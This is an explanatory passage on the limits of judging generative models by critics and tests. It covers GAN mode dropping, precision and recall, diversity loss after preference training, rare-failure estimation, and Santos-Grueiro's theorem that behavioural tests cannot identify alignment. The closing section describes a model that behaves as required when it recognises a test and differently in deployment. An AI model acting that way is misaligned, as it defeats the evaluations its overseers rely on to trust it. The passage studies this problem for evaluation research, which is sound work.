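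3. permission to query the program about any other patient
4. the program's code

The s/ε² result covers only the first two levels. A board that can ask questions is much harder to fool, and Dwork and colleagues prove that in some cases no efficient predictor can fool it. One version of the proof assumes that counting cliques, groups of mutually connected points in a network, takes a very long time. A standard argument for that assumption relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the assumption is now less secure. Another version needs only the milder assumption that efficient randomised algorithms can't solve every problem that can be solved with a modest amount of memory, and the refutation doesn't affect that assumption. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors should at least be able to query the algorithms they audit.

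### One critic is not every critic

The reply about efficient users holds only if every feasible critic fails to tell the model's outputs from the reference behaviour, and a developer has usually tried only a few critics. In Hasan's experiment, DistilBERT, which takes little compute to run, found a difference that RoBERTa had missed. A customer or a fraudster may also notice a difference that neither classifier detected.

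Cryptographers trust a pseudorandom generator because many people have spent years attacking it with different methods. Few chatbots have had comparable scrutiny, and critics trained in similar ways may share blind spots. A difference that no feasible critic can find today may also be easy to find in five years, which matters for outputs that people keep using, such as software.

### A small average advantage

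An advantage is an average over outputs, so a limit of 0.001 still allows a chatbot to give a dangerous reply once in a thousand times when the reference never does. A cryptographically negligible advantage would rule this out for any danger an efficient algorithm can recognise, but no finite test can show that an advantage is negligible. Even for a single critic, a developer would need about 2.7 million test outputs and a measured accuracy of 50% to get a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.001.

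### What the user learns later

The reply also assumes that the critic has all the information that users will have. Suppose half of a shop's parcels have left the warehouse. The staff check the records before they answer customers, while the chatbot says "sent" or "not sent yet" at random:

| Parcel | Reply | Staff | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | "Sent" | 50% | 25% |
| Sent | "Not sent yet" | 0% | 25% |
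| Not sent | "Sent" | 0% | 25% |
| Not sent | "Not sent yet" | 50% | 25% |

Both sources reply "sent" half the time, so the total variation distance between their replies is zero, and even a critic with unlimited computing power could do no better than chance. Adding the warehouse records raises the distance to 0.5, and a simple critic is then right 75% of the time. A customer whose parcel never left also finds this out, but only after waiting for it.

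Someone can also have information that the critics lack. The passwords a program generates from a seed may look random to every feasible critic, but a thief who knows the seed can reproduce them all.

A developer can reduce this problem by giving the critic more information, such as the warehouse records or the result of running the model's code, or by letting it ask the model further questions. That doesn't help with consequences that nobody can observe yet, such as whether a proposed experiment will work.

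### Whether training would find such a generator

Chen and colleagues say that ordinary GAN training is quite unlikely to produce the generator in their theorem. They suggest that training may steer networks away from such solutions, and that a proof of this could get around their result. Their theorem shows that a model's outputs can differ from the reference even when no feasible critic can tell them apart, but it gives no reason to expect that a particular chatbot's differences are this hard to detect. Someone could build such a generator on purpose, as Chen and colleagues did, but in an ordinary model, an undetected difference is much more likely to be one that a better critic, or the same critic with more information, could find.

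## Missing behaviours: evidence from image generators

After ordinary training, a GAN often omits whole kinds of output, a failure called mode dropping. This is hard to notice because every picture the GAN does produce may be fine, but a better critic can detect the omission.

### What an omission does to a critic's accuracy

A mode is a region where a distribution concentrates, such as photographs of churches with people outside, or support replies that refuse a request. Li and Malik (2018), in *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs*, use "mode dropping" for a model that gives low probability to some modes of the data. In the extreme case, the model never produces a set A of outputs, which makes up a share δ of the reference, and is otherwise perfect:

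q(x) = 0 for x in A, and q(x) = p(x)/(1 − δ) for every other x

The total variation distance is then exactly δ.

Suppose a shop's staff refuse 5% of requests, while its chatbot never refuses but otherwise writes just as they do. The best possible critic labels refusals "reference" and everything else "model". It correctly classifies all of the chatbot's replies but only 5% of the staff's, so its accuracy is 52.5%. The optimal GAN discriminator would output 1 for a refusal and 0.487 for any other reply, including all of the chatbot's.

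A judge that reads the chatbot's replies one at a time and decides whether each is acceptable will accept them all, because the staff could have written any of them. The only evidence of the omission is the refusals, which appear only among the staff's replies. If the chatbot instead replaced 5% of its replies with insults, the total variation distance would also be 0.05, but the judge would notice the first insult it read.

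### Why omissions cost a GAN so little

Li and Malik contrast GANs with models trained by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the model to make the training examples as probable as possible. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities of all the examples, so a near-zero probability for even one of them pulls the whole product towards zero. Training therefore heavily penalises the model for leaving out any example. A GAN's generator learns only from the discriminator's response to pictures it has already made, and it can improve its score by making fewer kinds of picture and making them well.

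The two directions of the Kullback–Leibler divergence show the same contrast. Maximum likelihood minimises the average of log p(x) − log q(x) over reference outputs, which is infinite for the chatbot that never refuses. Li and Malik cite a result by Martin Arjovsky and Léon Bottou that the most common version of GAN training, with an ideal discriminator, instead minimises the average of log q(x) − log p(x) over the model's outputs, apart from a bounded term. For the same chatbot, this average is only 0.051. For a chatbot that mixes in 5% of replies the staff would never write, the first average is 0.051 and the second is infinite.

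Before GANs, researchers could compare image generators fairly well by looking at their pictures, because maximum likelihood training had already forced the models to cover the training data. Li and Malik argue that researchers kept judging by appearance after GANs removed that guarantee. People also can't remember enough pictures to notice which kinds are missing.

### The birthday test

In a group of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is slightly over one half, although there are 365 possible birthdays. In general, repeats become likely once the number of draws reaches roughly the square root of the number of possibilities. Sanjeev Arora and Yi Zhang used this fact in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* to estimate how many different images a GAN can produce:

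1. Generate a batch of s images.
2. Use an automatic measure of similarity to pick out the 20 or so most similar pairs.
3. Look at those pairs and decide whether any are duplicates.
4. Repeat with new batches. If about half of them contain a duplicate, the generator has roughly s² different images.

Step 4 is a rounded version of the formula for N equally likely images, in which the chance of a repeat is about 1 − exp(−s²/2N). That chance is 50% when N ≈ 0.72s².

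Arora and Zhang tested GANs trained on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. With DCGAN, a standard design, batches of about 400 faces had at least a 50% chance of containing a duplicate. This suggests that the generator could produce about 160,000 different faces (or 115,000 by the exact formula), fewer than the training set contained. The generator had not simply memorised photographs, since the closest training images showed visibly different faces. A second method, ALI, which also trains an encoder, needed batches of about 1,000 for the same chance of a duplicate. That implies about a million different faces, five times the size of the training set but still few compared with the variety of human faces.

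When generating small pictures of animals and vehicles, a GAN that was among the best of its time produced duplicates in batches of 500 for aeroplanes and birds, 100 for cats and only 50 for cars. The figure for cars implies that the GAN could produce about 2,500 different ones.

The experiment mentioned earlier, in which variety grew with the discriminator's size and then levelled off, used eight DCGANs that differed only in the width of the discriminator's layers. Variety may have levelled off because further gains would have needed more layers too. Arora and Zhang call the experiment a crude first test. The result fits the theory that a generator with limited variety can pass a limited critic, but a wider discriminator may also train differently, which could explain the result instead.

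The birthday test has several limitations:

- Duplicates can come from one overused image instead of a short list. If a generator produces the same picture 10% of the time and never repeats any other, a batch of 20 contains a duplicate 61% of the time.
- A poor similarity measure misses duplicates, which makes the estimate too high.
- Someone has to decide what counts as a duplicate. Arora and Zhang couldn't do this for variational autoencoders, an older kind of generator, because the faces were too blurry.
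- The test gives a number but doesn't show what is missing.

The results for bedrooms were inconclusive. The most similar pairs were mostly corrupted images with the same noise pattern, and 43 of the 900 pictures were corrupted this way. The most similar clean pairs did not look alike.

The test works much better on the earlier model that picks its answers from a fixed list of 2.2 billion. Small critics can barely detect this model from single answers, but a sample of about 55,000 answers has an even chance of containing an exact repeat, and a sample of 115,000 has a 95% chance. A computer can find any repeats within seconds by sorting the answers. If the reference has 10^30 effective answers, a sample of the same size from it would almost certainly contain no repeats.

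Real support replies also repeat, because there are few natural ways to say when a shop closes, so a developer should compare the chatbot's rate of repeats with the staff's. A chatbot that stores one reply for each prompt is even easier to detect, since the developer only has to send the same prompt twice. Counting repeats can't detect a secure pseudorandom generator in practice, because with a 128-bit seed, a repeat becomes likely only after about 2 × 10^19 outputs.

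### Churches without people

In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) investigated what a generator leaves out of its pictures. They used a segmentation network to label every pixel in 10,000 generated images and 10,000 real ones with one of 336 classes, such as "bed" or "person". They then compared the average area that each class covered in the two sets and how the areas varied together, for instance whether pictures with more bed had more cushion.

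A single number summarises the comparison. If μ is the list of average areas and Σ the table of their variances and covariances, the distance between generated images (g) and training images (t) is

‖μ_g − μ_t‖² + Tr(Σ_g + Σ_t − 2(Σ_gΣ_t)^½)

where Tr adds up the entries on a table's diagonal. This is the formula for the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), with object areas in place of a network's features. For three GANs trained on bedrooms, the distance was 428.4 for WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN, so the newer designs came much closer to the real bedrooms.

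The results for individual object classes are more informative than the total. WGAN-GP generated too few beds, curtains and cushions. StyleGAN generated about the right number of these but too few doors, wardrobes and people. A Progressive GAN trained on churches generated too few people, cars and fences. Bau and colleagues compared two random samples of real bedrooms as a negative control and found only small differences.

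A low count of people could mean that the generator draws them so badly that the segmentation network doesn't recognise them. To check, Bau and colleagues took real photographs containing people or fences and searched for the closest picture to each that the generator's later layers could make. Those layers can make every picture that the whole generator can, and possibly more, so if they can't draw something, neither can the whole generator. The reconstructions showed the same scenes without the large figures or the fence, and contained no distorted people.

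A picture of a church with nobody outside is realistic, and the reference data contains many like it, so someone grading pictures one by one would have no reason to mark it down. But the result does not show that the discriminator was at chance, because it may have been able to detect the missing people without being able to train the generator to draw them.

The same method suits text if the developer can list the kinds of behaviour that matter and count them. If staff refuse 5% of requests, the chance that 59 independent staff replies include no refusals is under 5%, so a chatbot that never refuses would soon be noticeable. Counting can't reveal missing behaviours that aren't on the list, just as the segmentation network can't detect that an object outside its 336 classes is missing.

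### Precision and recall

A single distance cannot distinguish a model that leaves out good outputs from one that adds bad ones. Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* with real photographs from a set of ten classes, using five of the classes as the reference. A sample with only four of those five classes had a similar FID to a sample with all five and one extra.

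They replaced the single score with two. Precision is the share of the model's outputs that the reference could have produced, and recall is the share of the reference that the model could have produced. More exactly, a model q has precision α at recall β if some distribution μ, the part they have in common, satisfies

p = βμ + (1 − β)ν_p and q = αμ + (1 − α)ν_q

Here ν_p is the behaviour the model misses and ν_q is the behaviour it adds. For the chatbot that never refuses, μ is the chatbot's own distribution, so precision is 1 and recall is 0.95. For a chatbot that adds 5% insults, precision is 0.95 and recall is 1.

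Usually p and q also differ in how often they produce the outputs they share, and the possible pairs of precision and recall then form a curve instead of a single pair. Precision and recall are equal at the point on that curve where both are 1 minus the total variation distance between p and q.

Most later work uses a simpler version from Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*. It works as follows:

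1. Take 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images, and convert each to a list of features with a network already trained to recognise objects.
2. Around each real image, draw a ball in feature space that just reaches its third-nearest real neighbour. Do the same for the generated images.
3. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one real image's ball.
4. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one generated image's ball.

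Kynkäänniemi and colleagues measured precision and recall for StyleGAN with different amounts of truncation, which keeps the generator's random inputs close to their average. Heavy truncation gave clean but similar faces, with high precision and low recall. At the extreme, where every face is the same, recall was zero. They also found that BigGAN, another image generator, had very low recall for lemons and broccoli even though its FID for them was good. Pictures of lemons differ little from each other, so missing most of the variety adds little to the FID.

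Precision and recall also miss some differences between a model and its reference. In *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*, Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2022) point out that a model gets perfect scores on both if it can produce everything in the reference and nothing else, however wrong the frequencies are. In their example, the reference is mostly orange tabbies and calico cats, with a few caracals, a wild species. A model that generates mostly caracals and a few of the others still scores 1 on both. So would the chatbot from the first section, which refuses half as often as the reference. A model that copies its training data can also get perfect scores.

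Alaa and colleagues correct the first problem by repeating the measurement with only the most typical part of each distribution. For example, they measure what share of the model's outputs falls in the smallest region that contains 50% of the reference. That share should be 50%, and the same should hold for every other percentage and when the two distributions are swapped. They prove that a model passes all of these checks only if it matches the reference exactly. A separate "authenticity" score estimates how many outputs are not copies.

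The results of every version depend on the features. In the nearest-neighbour version they also depend on the size of the balls, and larger balls raise both scores. A recall of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean that the model is missing exactly 40% of the reference, and comparisons are fair only when the settings are the same.

### Critics that see batches

Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic?*, observes that a critic which scores one image at a time has no memory of earlier images. If a generator keeps producing the same excellent photograph, the critic gives it the same high score every time, while a person would become suspicious by about the third copy.

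Giving the critic several outputs from the same source removes this limitation. In the shop example, only batches of staff replies can contain refusals, and a batch of n staff replies contains at least one with probability 1 − 0.95^n. This probability is also the total variation distance between the two kinds of batch.

| Replies in the batch | Accuracy of the best possible critic |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% |
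| 10 | 70.1% |
| 20 | 82.1% |
| 59 | 97.6% |

Judging replies in batches uses more of them per decision, but it is still worthwhile here. With 1,000 test replies seen one at a time, even the best critic would reach statistical significance a little under half the time. With the same replies in 100 batches of ten, it would do so more than 99% of the time.

That critic already knows that refusals are what to look for. Theis analyses one that doesn't. It compares a batch's probability under the reference with its probability under a weighted mixture of every distribution that a computer program could describe, with more weight on simpler ones. For a batch of B outputs from a model q, its average score per output is at least

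KL(q, p) − (1/B)·log(1/π)

where KL(q, p) is the average of log q(x) − log p(x) over the model's outputs and π is the weight of q in the mixture. The second term is the cost of not knowing in advance what the model is like, and it shrinks as the batch grows. For the chatbot that never refuses, the first term is 0.051. If the chatbot's distribution takes 144 bits to describe, log(1/π) is 100, and the guarantee says nothing until the batch exceeds about 2,000 replies. A model that has memorised a large set of photographs takes far more bits to describe, so it could escape detection for much longer.

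Nobody can compute this mixture exactly, and Theis offers it as an ideal for practical critics to approximate. StyleGAN already uses a much simpler batch critic. Its discriminator has a layer that measures how much the images in a batch differ from each other, so it can penalise a generator whose images are too alike. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues removed this layer and retrained the GAN, precision rose and recall fell.

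### Newer image generators

Coverage has improved a great deal since the first of these studies. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Modeling via Drifting*, compare five kinds of generator on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using the nearest-neighbour version of precision and recall:

| Generator | Type | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep | GAN | 0.87 | 0.28 |
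| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| DiT-XL/2 | Diffusion | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| SiT-XL/2 | Flow | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Drifting Model L/2 | Drifting | 0.79 | 0.62 |

Diffusion models, flow models and the drifting model all train without a discriminator. Diffusion and flow models turn random noise into a picture over many small steps. The drifting model's training pulls each generated image towards real images and pushes it away from other generated ones, so a kind of picture that the model produces too rarely keeps attracting new samples. In a small two-dimensional example, a drifting model that started with all its points in one of two clusters spread out to cover both.

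BigGAN-deep has the best precision in the table and by far the worst recall, so someone judging the generators by the quality of individual pictures might have picked the one that left out the most. StyleGAN-XL has almost twice its recall, which suggests that training against a discriminator doesn't have to cause such large omissions. Deng and colleagues took the figures for the older models from earlier publications, so the small gaps between the last three rows may not mean much. The choice of features also matters, since the drifting model's FID was best at one setting, while a similar distance based on a different feature network was better at another.

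### Reduced variety in language models

Language models go through further training after they have learned to predict text. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured what this does to the variety of their answers. They used Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish a copy from each stage of training:

1. Supervised fine-tuning trains the base model on example answers.
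2. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely and the other less.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards it for answers that pass a check, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems.

Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, converted each answer to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured variety as the average distance between these lists. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety. "Think" models write out their reasoning before they answer, and "Instruct" models answer directly.

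| Version | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

An AI judge preferred both versions' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, but the variety of the stories fell by 63%. As with the churches, grading one output at a time showed the improvement but not the loss of variety. Counting different words and phrases would also have been misleading. By that measure, the Think model's stories became more varied because it used a wider vocabulary, even though the stories themselves became more similar.

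Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among the correct answers only. In one set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all of it had come from removing wrong answers. In mathematics, 57–64% remained, and 83% remained in a test of following precise instructions. The base model is therefore a poor stand-in for reference behaviour, because a tuned model that no longer produces the base model's errors becomes less varied without losing anything its developers wanted.

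Other studies also find that variety falls, but at different stages of training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports Liu's finding that supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work finding that, after preference training, 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, produced answers that all meant the same thing. *Mind the Gap* (2025) also found a steep drop at DPO in earlier OLMo models, and lower recall in tuned models than in base models. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the timing depends on the training data. The Think model learned from the answers of only two other models, and this had already narrowed its range before DPO.

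Making the sampling more random does not reliably restore missing behaviours. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) found that raising a model's temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more likely, often reduces recall because the additional outputs are less like the reference. Asking the model about its own behaviour may not help either. *Sample What You Say* (2026) describes research in which tuned models repeatedly gave the same answer when asked for a random draw, although they could describe the correct distribution. Such a model might explain that a fair coin lands heads half the time, but still answer "heads" whenever someone asks it to toss one.

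Different models may also give similar answers. For each open-ended request, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models on average. In the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, the answers reportedly formed only two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated this experiment with 15 newer models. Of 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river, but the rest compared it to many other things, including sculptors, pickpockets and glaciers. They also criticised the threshold for calling two answers similar, because between 20% and 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas in response to the same request exceeded it. The original pairs exceeded it two to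 three times as often, so some of the effect remains. However, people may also often compare time to a river, and without a sample of human answers, nobody can say how much more repetitive the models are.

### How far the comparison with GANs goes

In both cases, single outputs can look excellent while the range of outputs shrinks, and a judge that grades them one at a time will miss the loss. *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (2024) found the same pattern in language models, using scores borrowed from image research. Tuned models had higher precision and lower recall than models without that tuning.

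Behaviours go missing from GANs and preference-tuned language models for different reasons. GAN training is supposed to reproduce the reference, so anything missing is a failure. Some narrowing is intended in preference training, which is supposed to change the model's behaviour. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising a reward also favours narrow behaviour in itself. The language-model studies also did not involve a discriminator whose accuracy had fallen to chance. They are evidence about what graders of single outputs overlook, and a newly trained discriminator might easily tell a tuned model's stories from the base model's. Language models trained against a discriminator, such as the one that learned to imitate GPT-5-Chat, are a closer parallel to GANs.

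A language model is also less likely to lose a behaviour completely. It first learns by maximum likelihood, which gives some probability to everything in its training data. Many developers then penalise it for moving too far from that starting point. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best model under such a penalty gives each output a probability proportional to

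π₀(x)·exp(V(x)/τ)

where π₀ is the starting model, V is the reward and τ is the strength of the penalty. This is never zero if π₀(x) isn't. It can still be tiny. If refusals start at 20%, earn one point less than other replies and τ is 0.1, their share falls to about one in 88,000, and a test of 10,000 replies would probably contain none. Many systems also discard the least likely words at each step, which can turn a rare behaviour into an absent one.

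Behaviour that a model still produces with low probability can sometimes be recovered without retraining. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased the measured variety of answers. But Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when the model is used can't solve the problem alone. Their main evidence is that switching off the Think models' written reasoning didn't bring variety back, which is only weak evidence about other prompts.

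A language model gives a probability for any text, so its developers can check whether it still refuses without waiting for a refusal to appear. They can compare the probability of each of a few hundred staff-written refusals before and after preference training. If the refusals have become a thousand times less likely while other staff-written replies are about as likely as before, the chatbot has probably stopped refusing, even if every reply it gives looks fine.

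## Rare, costly and context-dependent behaviour

The shop's staff refuse one time in twenty, so a chatbot that never refuses has lost part of their behaviour. Developers often worry more about failures that are far rarer, such as a fatal piece of medical advice. Such failures can occur even when the total variation distance looks negligible, and they may be much more or less frequent in use than in a test.

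### What a small distance guarantees

Suppose a developer knows that the total variation distance between a model's outputs and the reference is at most ε. Then for any set A of outputs, such as all refusals,

|p(A) − q(A)| ≤ ε

A critic could label every output in A "reference" and everything else "model". Its advantage would be |p(A) − q(A)|, and no critic's advantage exceeds the total variation distance. If staff refuse 5% of requests and ε is 0.01, the chatbot must refuse between 4% and 6%.

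A similar limit applies to harm. Let ℓ(x) be the loss that output x causes, on a scale from 0 to L. Then

|E_p[ℓ(x)] − E_q[ℓ(x)]| ≤ εL

The bound holds because the loss divided by L lies between 0 and 1, so a critic could use it as the probability of labelling x "reference". The difference in average loss is then L times that critic's advantage. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, proves the bound with an extra factor of 2, which is unnecessary when losses can't be negative. If no reply can cost a shop more than £20 and ε is 0.01, replacing the staff with the chatbot raises the average cost by at most 20p per reply.

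Both limits cover every behaviour at once, including those nobody thought to check. They need an upper limit on the total variation distance, which no critic's accuracy can provide. The limit on loss is also useful only if the worst outcome is fairly cheap. If a pharmacy's chatbot could give advice that leads to a £10 million claim, the same ε allows an extra £100,000 per reply. Reducing that to 20p would take an ε of one in 50 million.

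Heavy use causes a similar problem. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, an ε of 0.001 allows 2.5 million harmful replies a day that the reference would never give. Even a failure rate of one in a million would mean 2,500 failures a day.

### One dangerous reply in a thousand

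Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply once in 1,000 times, the staff never do, and their replies are otherwise identical. The total variation distance is 0.001, so even the best possible critic is right only 50.05% of the time. By the power formula, a test needs about 6.2 million replies to have an 80% chance of detecting that this accuracy is better than chance.

Someone who already knows what to look for needs far fewer replies. The chance that at least one of n replies from the chatbot is dangerous is 1 − 0.999^n, which reaches 95% at about n = 3,000.

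| Rate of dangerous replies | Best possible accuracy | Replies for an accuracy test (80% power) | Replies for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50.5% | 62,000 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50.05% | 6.2 million | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50.005% | 620 million | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 50.00005% | 6.2 trillion | 3 million |

The accuracy test is inefficient because nearly all the labels it counts are guesses. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each of the 6.2 million test replies comes from the staff or the chatbot. About 3,100 of the replies will be dangerous, and the critic will get all of those right. It can only guess at the rest, and the number of correct guesses typically varies by chance by about 1,200 in either direction. A direct search avoids this noise because it ignores the ordinary replies. Since the staff never give dangerous replies, finding one is enough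 to show that the chatbot differs from them.

This saving requires the developer to know in advance which failure to look for. Someone searching for dangerous medical advice may not notice that the chatbot also reveals other customers' addresses. The search also needs a reliable way to recognise the failure. If an automatic detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and the failure occurs once in a thousand replies, 3,000 replies will give about 30 false alarms and 3 real cases, which a person can sort out in an hour. If the failure occurs once in a million replies, the same detector will give about 30,000 false alarms for every 3 real cases.

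A critic can still help a developer find unexpected failures if the developer looks at its individual scores instead of its accuracy. The optimal GAN discriminator would output 0 for a dangerous reply and 0.50025 for any other, so sorting the chatbot's replies with the lowest score first would put the dangerous ones at the top. However, a real critic would have to learn this from examples, and only about ten of every 10,000 chatbot replies would be dangerous.

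### Estimating the probability of a rare failure

Reading random outputs becomes impractical for failures much rarer than one in 10,000. Several recent methods estimate such probabilities from far fewer samples.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a small sample can miss. The researchers put 313 harmful requests to five chat models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each. More sampling also changed which models looked safest.

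Their method is importance sampling, which draws from a distribution where the rare event is common and then corrects for the change. They shift the model's internal activations to make a version that gives harmful answers more often. They sample from this version and multiply each harmful answer by

(probability under the original model) / (probability under the altered one)

Suppose the altered model gives harmful answers 20% of the time, and each is 2,000 times less likely under the original. A sample of 500 from the altered model would contain about 100 harmful answers, each with a weight of 0.0005. Their weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimated rate of one in 10,000 for the original model. An ordinary sample of 500 from the original would probably contain no harmful answers. In experiments, the method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times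 fewer samples.

Liu and colleagues generate many answers in parallel without using the altered model, pausing at intervals to compare the unfinished ones. They copy those that seem likely to lead to the rare event and drop some of the others, adjusting the weights so that the final estimate is right on average. For a toxic continuation of a children's story with a probability of about 1.2 in 100,000, estimates from the better versions of their method came within 5% of the true value when averaged over 40 runs. But the spread between runs was larger than the probability itself, so a single run could be badly wrong.

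Their method partly reduces the need to know the failure in advance. If the developer later adopts a broader definition of "toxic", the old samples still give an estimate that is right on average. Liu and colleagues tested this by lowering the score at which a story counted as toxic. Two methods that had concentrated on the original definition then underestimated the probability by about 60%.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimate even smaller probabilities, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They split a rare event into a chain of more common ones, just as nine steps with a one-in-ten chance each could make up a one-in-a-billion event. They tested this only on very small models, and the event was a particular word becoming the most likely next one. Older methods, which search for inputs that trigger the event,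 often found none and returned an estimate of zero. Such an estimate is as ambiguous as a critic at chance, because either the event is extremely rare or the search failed.

The best estimator also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Parulekar and Liu's method usually did best when overestimates and underestimates were about equally harmful. An older method that tends to overestimate could do better when underestimates were much more harmful, as they would be for a catastrophic failure.

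A developer may care more about the riskiest of many future requests than about any one request. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast that highest risk from a small test set. They measure the probability that the model responds to each test request with the unwanted behaviour, then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities using extreme value statistics.

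Each tenfold increase in the number of requests shrinks the exponent of the highest probability by roughly the same fraction. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a 10⁻⁶ probability of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Shrinking it by another third gives about 2.7, so the riskiest of 10,000 requests should have a probability of around one in 460.

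In a test that used 900 requests to forecast misuse in a simulated deployment of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer that a failure is likely to appear, but not to certify that it won't.

All these methods need an automatic scorer or a fixed target, so someone must still describe the failure beforehand. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) separates estimating the probability of rare outputs from exploring what they look like. Exploration might reveal failures that nobody had listed, but the sampler still needs a measure of which outputs count as unusual.

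### Inputs outside the test

Angell and colleagues also asked another language model to reword each harmful request in 25 ways. Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. The chance was 19% for a rewording with nearly the same meaning, so an accurate estimate for one wording can be badly wrong for another.

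Total variation distance depends on the inputs in the same way. Razeghi shows that when the model and the reference receive the same mix of inputs, the overall distance is the average of the distances for each input. Suppose a chatbot matches the staff perfectly except on questions in Welsh, where it gives only replies that the staff never would. If one test question in 1,000 is in Welsh, the overall distance is 0.001. In a town where half the customers write in Welsh, it is 0.5. The limits on events and losses apply to the mix of inputs in the test, not to the town's.

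Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests included little snow and whose owner lives where it snows constantly. Let s be the share of snowy trips in the test and d their share in use. Let L be the difference in average loss between snowy trips and others for an unsafe car. Srivastava compares this car with a safe one that behaves identically except in snow. However cleverly a tester estimates the risk from m random test trips, the average error for at least one of the two cars is no less than

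(dL/4)·(1 − s)^m

The factor (1 − s)^m is the probability that the test contains no snowy trip, in which case the results for the two cars look the same. Suppose one test trip in 10,000 is snowy, half of the owner's trips are, and L is 1. After 1,000 test trips, there is still a 90% chance that none was snowy, and the average error is at least 0.11. After 30,000 trips, that chance falls to 5% and the minimum average error to 0.006. More testing therefore lowers the minimum average error unless s is zero.

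A model can also change its own inputs. Suppose a developer tests a chatbot by having it write the next reply in conversations that staff began. In use, the chatbot will have written the earlier replies too. If it is slightly ruder than the staff, customers may become angrier, and after five messages it may face a kind of conversation that never appeared in the test.

### Why behaviour may not identify alignment

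A model is aligned only if it behaves as intended in every situation that matters, and a test covers a small part of them. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, treats this as a problem of identifiability. A hidden property is identifiable if models that differ in it always give different distributions of test results. The main theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The tester observes the model's behaviour in only a limited set of situations.
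2. The model's behaviour can depend on clues that tend to accompany a test, such as the format of a prompt.
3. Two possible models exist that behave identically in every tested situation, including their response to any clues there, but differently elsewhere.

Under these assumptions, no behavioural test can determine which of the two models a developer has. The probability of a test conversation depends on the tester's messages, the clues and the model's replies. The tester's messages and the clues follow the same distribution for both models, and by the third assumption so do the replies. Every possible transcript therefore has the same probability under both models. The total variation distance between their test results is zero, so even a perfect critic with unlimited data would do no better than chance.

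A simulation in the same paper shows how far apart the two models can be. Two agents each have to cross a grid that contains lava and a bridge. Guard rails always surround the bridge in the tests, but appear only half the time in use. The first agent avoids lava in both cases, while the second takes a risky shortcut when there are few guard rails. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

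The theorem covers this behaviour whether or not the agent intends to deceive. An agent that had only learned to steer by the guard rails would also do well in the test and badly without them.

The theorem's conclusion follows almost immediately from its third assumption, so the main disagreement is about how often that assumption matters. A large language model could certainly implement either kind of behaviour. A possible objection is that training favours simple solutions, and behaving differently in tests than elsewhere is more complicated. Santos-Grueiro demonstrated that a current language model can behave as required in a recognisable test and differently outside it, but this is weak evidence about how often ordinary training produces such a model.

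Santos-Grueiro calls behavioural tests "indispensable" for assessing capabilities and filtering out clearly incompetent systems. They can find specific failures and put an upper bound on how often those failures happen under the tested conditions. The theorem rules out the stronger claim that passing the test shows how the model will behave everywhere.

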